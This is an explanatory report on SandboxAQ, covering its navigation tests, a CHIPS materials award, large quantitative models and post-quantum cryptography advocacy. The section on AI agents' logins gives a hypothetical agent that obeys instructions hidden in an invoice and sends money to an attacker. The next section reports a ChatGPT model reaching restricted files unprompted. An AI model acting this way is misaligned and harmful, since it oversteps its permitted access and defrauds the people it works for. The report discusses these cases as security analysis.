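Aviation standards generally require an aircraft to stay within a stated distance for 95% of the time. Acubed's *Magnetic Navigation at Scale* reports that AQNav met the standard for flying between airports throughout the tests. Runway approaches commonly require about 0.3 nautical miles, or 556 meters, and AQNav was within that distance only 64% of the time. SandboxAQ (2025) highlighted a best result of under 74 meters, from a one-hour flight over California. It also explained that engineers had recorded the data in flight and run it through the system later, so no pilot steered by AQNav in these tests.

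In summer 2026 AQNav flew on Lumberjack, a Northrop Grumman attack drone cheap enough to lose. The test took place at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, a month after Northrop Grumman set the goal, according to Seapower's *Northrop Grumman's Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026), which reproduces the manufacturer's press release. SandboxAQ (2026) announced the test on September 9, calling it the first reported use of magnetic navigation on an expendable drone, and said engineers had installed the software in less than an hour.

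Neither company published an accuracy figure. Northrop Grumman called the system "jam-proof", which is plausible for a sensor that receives no radio signals, but this does not show how far off course the drone flew. D'Urso (2026) noted in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* that Lumberjack also carried a visual navigation system. A successful flight would therefore not show how well magnetic navigation works alone.

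SandboxAQ has serious competition here. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, includes AQNav in its quantum-sensing program, but the magnetic system it tested on an Embraer 170 jet between Seattle and southern Alaska was Honeywell's. Harper (2026) reported the test in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* the day before the Lumberjack announcement.

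### The CHIPS award

On June 17, 2026, the US Department of Commerce awarded SandboxAQ $500 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The award exceeds the company's whole Series E. It pays for a search for new materials in four areas, which NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ* describes:

- replacements for PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", in coolants, lubricants, coatings and surface treatments
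- catalysts for making chip chemicals and cleaning factory exhaust
- magnets without rare earths, since China makes more than 90% of the neodymium magnets that chipmaking equipment needs
- batteries for backup power that rely less on lithium and cobalt from China

SandboxAQ plans to simulate the physics and chemistry of millions of candidate materials, use AI to narrow them down, and test the most promising in the laboratory. American manufacturers would then produce the best ones. SandboxAQ already sells the screening. For factory production, a material must also be pure, affordable and acceptable to chipmakers, who are slow to change a process that works.

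In return, the government gets a non-controlling minority stake. Quantum Computing Report's *SandboxAQ Secures $500 Million CHIPS Act R&D Award* reports that the shares carry no votes and that the government will also receive royalties when SandboxAQ licenses its formulas to manufacturers. The Commerce Department's announcement does not give the size of the stake. For comparison, an investor who put $500 million into a company worth $5.75 billion before the investment would own 8% of it.

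The announcement also gives no deadlines, number of materials to deliver or payment schedule, so outsiders have little basis for judging in a year or two whether the project is on track. The signed agreement may well contain such terms.

### What SandboxAQ sells

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that SandboxAQ was having trouble selling its technology. The company closed its largest disclosed round of new money four months later, which suggests that the report did not scare off investors. Revenue would be a better sign of whether customers were buying, but SandboxAQ is private, does not disclose revenue, and describes outside estimates as speculative. EarthWeb, as a listed company, had to publish its sales and losses.

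SandboxAQ's public deals tend to be for research and trials. The Air Force contracts paid for development, Acubed renewed a partnership to evaluate AQNav, and the CHIPS award funds a search for new materials. These deals brought money or interest from demanding organizations, but they don't show that many companies pay for SandboxAQ's products year after year, which a business valued at $5.75 billion would eventually need.

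In 2026 the company began reaching customers through larger firms. In June, Google Cloud agreed to offer SandboxAQ's large quantitative models for drug discovery, materials science and chipmaking, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for science*. In August, SandboxAQ made AQCat, its tool for screening catalysts, generally available through Claude Science, a service from the AI company Anthropic (SandboxAQ, 2026). With these arrangements, SandboxAQ doesn't have to win over every laboratory itself, which should help if selling was the difficulty.

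SandboxAQ, a company known for quantum sensors and chemistry, has entered the crowded market for office software. Its latest product, Switch Rooms, is a shared workspace for office staff and AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools as well as answer questions. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SandboxAQ adds shared rooms to workplace AI platform* that the company added group conversations and connections to Google Workspace, GitHub and other common programs in November.

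## Hidary's positions on AI, quantum computing and security

In February 2026 Hidary published an opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, "America Needs AI That Can Do Math". According to SandboxAQ's *America needs AI for the Real World* (2026), he argued that countries will lead in AI by modeling the physical world precisely, much more than by generating the most content. He had in mind materials, energy storage, drugs, chips and defense, on which economic strength and national security depend. In International Policy Digest's *Education in the Age of AI*, the consultant James Carlini paraphrases what is almost certainly the same article as saying that language models alone will not keep America ahead, and that mathematical AI and quantum computing will decide who leads.

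Hidary was making a bolder version of this case by September 2024, when he predicted in *After ChatGPT, what's the next evolution of AI?* (Hidary, 2024) that large quantitative models (LQMs) would affect business and society more than large language models (LLMs). He noted that LLMs might run out of text to train on by 2028, while simulations could supply LQMs with almost unlimited data. By spring 2026, he was describing the two as complementary. In a Bloomberg interview, *Beyond LLMs*, he said that language models save companies money and quantitative models create new products, and he predicted that the two would start exchanging information inside large companies that year.

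### From simulation to prediction

SandboxAQ's catalyst model shows how an LQM works. A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction, and its performance depends heavily on how strongly molecules stick to its surface. Chemists can calculate this with density functional theory, which approximates the behavior of a material's electrons, but one calculation can take hours. SandboxAQ runs many of them, labels each simulated surface with the resulting energy, and trains a neural network to predict the energy from the arrangement of atoms. SandboxAQ's *Expanding Language Models into the Physical World* (2026) reports that the trained model runs 20,000 times as fast as the original method, which would cut a ten-hour calculation to about two seconds. Chemists can then simulate the best candidates in full and test a few in the laboratory. They still need the laboratory tests because the network also learns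 the simulation's errors.

Drug discovery fits this scheme less easily. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Chemists often measure potency as an IC50, the concentration that cuts the protein's activity by half. Public databases hold more than a million such measurements, but few include a 3D structure of the drug bound to the protein. PDBbind, a widely used collection, has fewer than 20,000 experimental structures with measured binding strengths, according to *GatorAffinity*, a paper on a prediction model developed outside SandboxAQ.

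SandboxAQ released the SAIR dataset in June 2025 to fill this gap. Lemos, Beckwith and colleagues describe in *SAIR* how they started from the potency measurements in two public databases and removed unreliable entries and pairs whose structure was already known. That left 1,048,857 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. For each pair they ran Boltz-1x, an open AI model that predicts how a protein and a molecule fit together, and kept five predicted structures, 5,244,285 in all. This took about 130,000 hours of computing on Nvidia graphics chips, a little over seven minutes per pair.

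SAIR therefore combines structures predicted by another AI model, rather than by a physics simulation, with potencies measured in a laboratory. Hidary's almost unlimited supply of data does not include those measurements.

About 3% of SAIR's structures fail basic physical checks, mostly because the predicted molecule is under more strain than a real one would be. Structures that pass can still be wrong. For tau, the protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease, the model proposed well over a thousand different binding sites for 345 molecules, though it made only five attempts at each. *BioPipelines*, which describes a set of protein-design tools, warns that models of this type do worse on unfamiliar proteins and often put a molecule in the best-known pocket when it binds elsewhere. *Flowr.root*, which describes a model that designs drug molecules, applied stricter filters and kept only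 30% of SAIR's structures.

Lemos and colleagues also used SAIR to test existing programs that estimate binding strength. A graph neural network did best, but none of the programs ranked the molecules well. They did about as well as Boltz-1x's confidence in its own structures, which had a rank correlation of 0.27 with measured potency (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). The machine-learning programs were trained on experimental structures, so the test doesn't show how well a model trained on SAIR would do.

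The launch announcement made stronger claims than the paper. According to insideHPC's *SandboxAQ Announces ‘SAIR’ Open Dataset for Drug Discovery* (2025), models trained on SAIR can predict binding accurately and at least 1,000 times faster than physics-based methods. The speed is believable because a trained network does far less arithmetic than a simulation, but the paper does not establish that the predictions are accurate.

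### How well the claim holds up

Hidary's argument about data is his strongest. Text contains only what people have written down, which doesn't include how tightly a molecule that doesn't exist yet will bind to a protein. Someone has to measure or simulate that. Hidary told Fox Business that for a new molecule "we don't want to use a model trained on Reddit and cat pictures", as ITPro's *Why SandboxAQ thinks large quantitative models have immense enterprise potential* reports. The GatorAffinity paper also attributes slow progress to scarce data, and its model was trained partly on SAIR.

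The headline about AI that can do math has held up less well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, a company known for chatbots, posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. That is far more new mathematics than anyone has credited to an LQM. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*.

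But mathematicians can check a proof by logic alone, while determining whether a drug reaches a tumor without poisoning the patient requires physical data. So OpenAI's results weaken the idea that difficult quantitative reasoning needs a separate kind of AI, but they don't remove the need for that data.

Language models can also act as agents that choose a simulation program, set it up, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. SandboxAQ now sells this combination. Its home page, *Use Claude to Access Our Large Quantitative Models (LQMs)*, presents the language model as the interface and the LQM as the source of the answer. Hidary predicted that the two would start working together in 2026, and they did, at least at his own company. His ranking of the two is harder to defend, because a country with excellent simulations and weak general models would lack the software that increasingly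 plans and runs the research.

Hidary told Bloomberg that over 80% of GDP is "quantitative, not language-oriented", without giving a source. The figure needs more support, because services such as health care, education, law and government make up most of the American economy, and people do much of that work in words.

In 2024 he also wrote that LQMs had raised the hit rate in Alzheimer's research at the University of California, San Francisco, by 50 to 100 times. A hit is a molecule that binds to the target. If one molecule in 1,000 normally binds, the new rate would be between one in 20 and one in 10, which would save a laboratory a great deal of work. But many drugs that bind well later fail because they are toxic or do not help patients, and Hidary puts the failure rate at 88%.

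### Is an LQM a distinct kind of model?

SandboxAQ uses the name "large quantitative model" (LQM) for models of catalysts, battery materials, drug binding and financial risk. These models have no common design. They train on numerical or scientific data and produce numbers, but so do AI weather models, which are not generally called LQMs.

Researchers outside SandboxAQ have built very similar systems. Boltz-2, a free successor to the model behind SAIR, predicts binding strength about 1,000 times faster than a leading physics-based method and comes close to its accuracy in preliminary tests, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. SandboxAQ reports the same speedup for its own binding model, AQAffinity, which it built on the open model OpenFold3. The distinction between LQMs and LLMs is also becoming less clear. *MolRGen* (2026) uses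 protein pockets from SAIR to train and test reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering) on designing new molecules.

"LQM" is therefore best understood as SandboxAQ's name for a group of products. The company also promises "No Hallucinations" on its home page, which is too strong a claim. A quantitative model won't invent a legal case, but it can give a precise and completely wrong number for a molecule unlike any in its training data.

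### Why quantum computers threaten encryption

Hidary's other main warning is that quantum computers will break the encryption that protects banks, governments and most internet traffic. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on a number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone may know this number, but reading the messages requires the primes, which ordinary computers can't find in any practical amount of time if the number is large enough.

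In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor large numbers. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, 15 can be factored by taking successive powers of 7 and keeping only the remainders after dividing by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can't find the length of the pattern in a reasonable time. A quantum computer can process many powers in a single quantum state and use interference to cancel out the wrong lengths.

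Two months after SandboxAQ became independent, Hidary and nine co-authors from SandboxAQ and Google published a guide to the problem in *Nature*, *Transitioning organizations to post-quantum cryptography* (Joseph, Misoczki et al., 2022). It cited an estimate that breaking 2048-bit RSA, the most common key size, would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google's machine had 53 in 2019. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote that estimate, cut it to under a million in May 2025.

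"Transitioning organizations to post-quantum cryptography" urges organizations to start immediately, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it once a large enough quantum computer exists. Changing encryption is also slow. For example, elliptic-curve cryptography, proposed in the 1980s, took more than two decades to come into wide use, even though it was more efficient than RSA.

A simple rule, usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, combines these concerns:

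years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate < years until the machine exists

Suppose a hospital starts replacing its encryption in 2026, needs five years to finish, and must keep records private for ten. A record that someone copies in 2031, just before the work ends, should stay private until 2041, so the old encryption has to hold for 15 years. In a 2021 survey that the Nature paper cites, more than half of the experts thought a code-breaking machine was more likely than not within 15 years, or by 2036. If it arrives in 2036, that record will be exposed five years too early. Replacing the encryption doesn't protect records that thieves have already copied.

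The rule assumes the worst case, in which somebody has copied the data and thinks it worth time on a scarce and expensive quantum computer. That is more likely for diplomatic cables than for most hospital records. Joseph and colleagues advised any organization whose data stays sensitive for more than five years to consider switching immediately. They also recommended replacing the methods that set up secret keys before replacing digital signatures, because stored traffic is already at risk, while an attacker can't forge a signature until the machine exists.

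### The 2029 forecast and the federal order

Hidary has since moved his estimate much earlier, telling Bloomberg that recent announcements made it likely that a quantum computer could start cracking today's encryption by 2029. In the hospital example, that would leave three years to cover 15. He was relying on progress reports from the industry, and hardware companies have an incentive to be optimistic about their own schedules. But even if 2029 is wrong, a migration that takes years has to start before anyone knows the date.

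On June 22, 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409 on post-quantum cryptography. Hidary welcomed it the same day in a SandboxAQ (2026) press release, saying the government was "drawing a clear line in the sand". According to the company, federal agencies must appoint someone to lead the work within 30 days and list their most important systems. The company also says new purchasing rules will require contractors to meet the government's post-quantum standards by the end of 2030, which would be a year too late if Hidary is right about 2029.

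The order should help SandboxAQ, whose AQtive Guard software finds the encryption in an organization's systems and helps replace it. As with Cash for Clunkers, Hidary wants the government to speed up the replacement of old technology, but this time his company sells part of the solution. Google's security staff, who co-wrote the Nature paper, and the government's standards agency, which chose the new algorithms, also support migrating. But anyone can use those algorithms for free, and companies such as Google and Cloudflare are already building them into internet services. Many organizations will get much of their protection through ordinary updates, so AQtive Guard is most useful for old or forgotten internal systems.

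Researchers have also made progress against RSA with ordinary computers. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's Claude model to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). The public record was 829 bits from 2020 until that month. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

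This makes it urgent to find and replace old 1024-bit keys, which supports Hidary's case for taking an inventory. It does not make 2048-bit keys practical to break. By the standard formula for the best known method on ordinary computers, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, while a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. The factoring record is also not evidence of when a large quantum computer will arrive.

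AI that is good at mathematics might also find flaws in the newer post-quantum methods, which researchers have studied for less time. The Nature paper's advice to run an old and a new method together, so that an attacker must break both, looks even more sensible now than in 2022.

### AI agents with their own logins

Hidary sees AI agents mainly as a problem of access. An agent that pays invoices, for example, needs a login or digital key for the accounting system. Companies often give such accounts more access than the task requires and never let the keys expire. In *Non-human identities*, a World Economic Forum article, Hidary (2025) warned that these accounts were multiplying faster than security teams could monitor them. In the Bloomberg interview he said that hackers who take over an agent get "the keys to the kingdom". He also worried about the cost of agents, comparing them to children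 who shop online without telling their parents.

At the forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, he called language models "a vector of cyber attack" (Combs, 2026, *GPS jamming and cybersecurity loom large at Davos*). He pointed to state-backed hackers who had used Anthropic's AI to break into organizations, and to employees who paste company secrets into public chatbots. As an example, he said that material from two Samsung engineers had become "part of the data that you can query today". That claim goes too far, because even if a chatbot company trains on what users type, a stranger can't necessarily retrieve it on request.

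He recommends listing every agent's accounts and keys, giving each agent only the access it needs, and replacing keys automatically. SandboxAQ's AQtive Guard addresses the first step, and the company works with the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks to find weak points. His advice is sound and fairly standard. It limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but doesn't stop the agent from misusing access it needs. For example, an agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice could use a valid login to send money to an attacker.

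### Regulation, loss of control and China

Hidary's public statements about AI that pursues the wrong goals are hard to find. The closest is in his October 2025 article, which calls badly managed encryption and access rights "an open invitation to AI agents to go rogue". As examples of autonomous systems exceeding their limits, he cited the 1988 Morris worm, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, and a 2024 security exercise in which a ChatGPT model reached restricted files without instructions to do so. Only the last involved an AI model. The other two were programs that spread further than their makers intended, which is a different problem from an AI system choosing a harmful way to reach its goal. Better control of logins would help with both problems, but it wouldn't improve the AI system's choices.

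He supports federal rules on encryption, as his response to the June order shows. In the October article he also praised earlier federal requirements for what he described as "real-time" inventories of encryption, though the White House budget office asked agencies for one inventory a year in its 2022 memo. His statements on whether governments should license, test or restrict AI models are as scarce as those on loss of control.

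He is much more outspoken about adoption. In Davos he said that companies that embrace AI will grow and those that don't will die, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI or die; India on right track* (2026). His book, *AI or Die*, is also meant to teach organizations to protect themselves from AI's "downsides", according to SandboxAQ's *Is your organization just ticking the AI box or driving core value?*. His advice to adopt AI is in some tension with his warning that companies are deploying agents faster than they can secure them. He would presumably answer that they should adopt AI and secure it at the same time, with help from companies like his.

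He presents quantum technology as a national competition. In March 2026 he joined the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy, which will recommend a national strategy. SandboxAQ (2026) lists the commission's priorities as a secure supply of skilled people, hardware and parts; better algorithms and security; and practical systems that combine quantum and ordinary computers. Public money makes most sense for training and supply chains, which benefit the whole industry but give no single company much reason to pay for them. It is harder to justify for products that Google and IBM already have strong reasons to develop.

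SandboxAQ refers only to competing nations in general in its summary of the February article and its announcement about the commission, though China is the obvious rival. Hidary made much the same argument about India in Davos, saying it could not thrive globally without embracing AI. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of SandboxAQ, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which convened the quantum commission.
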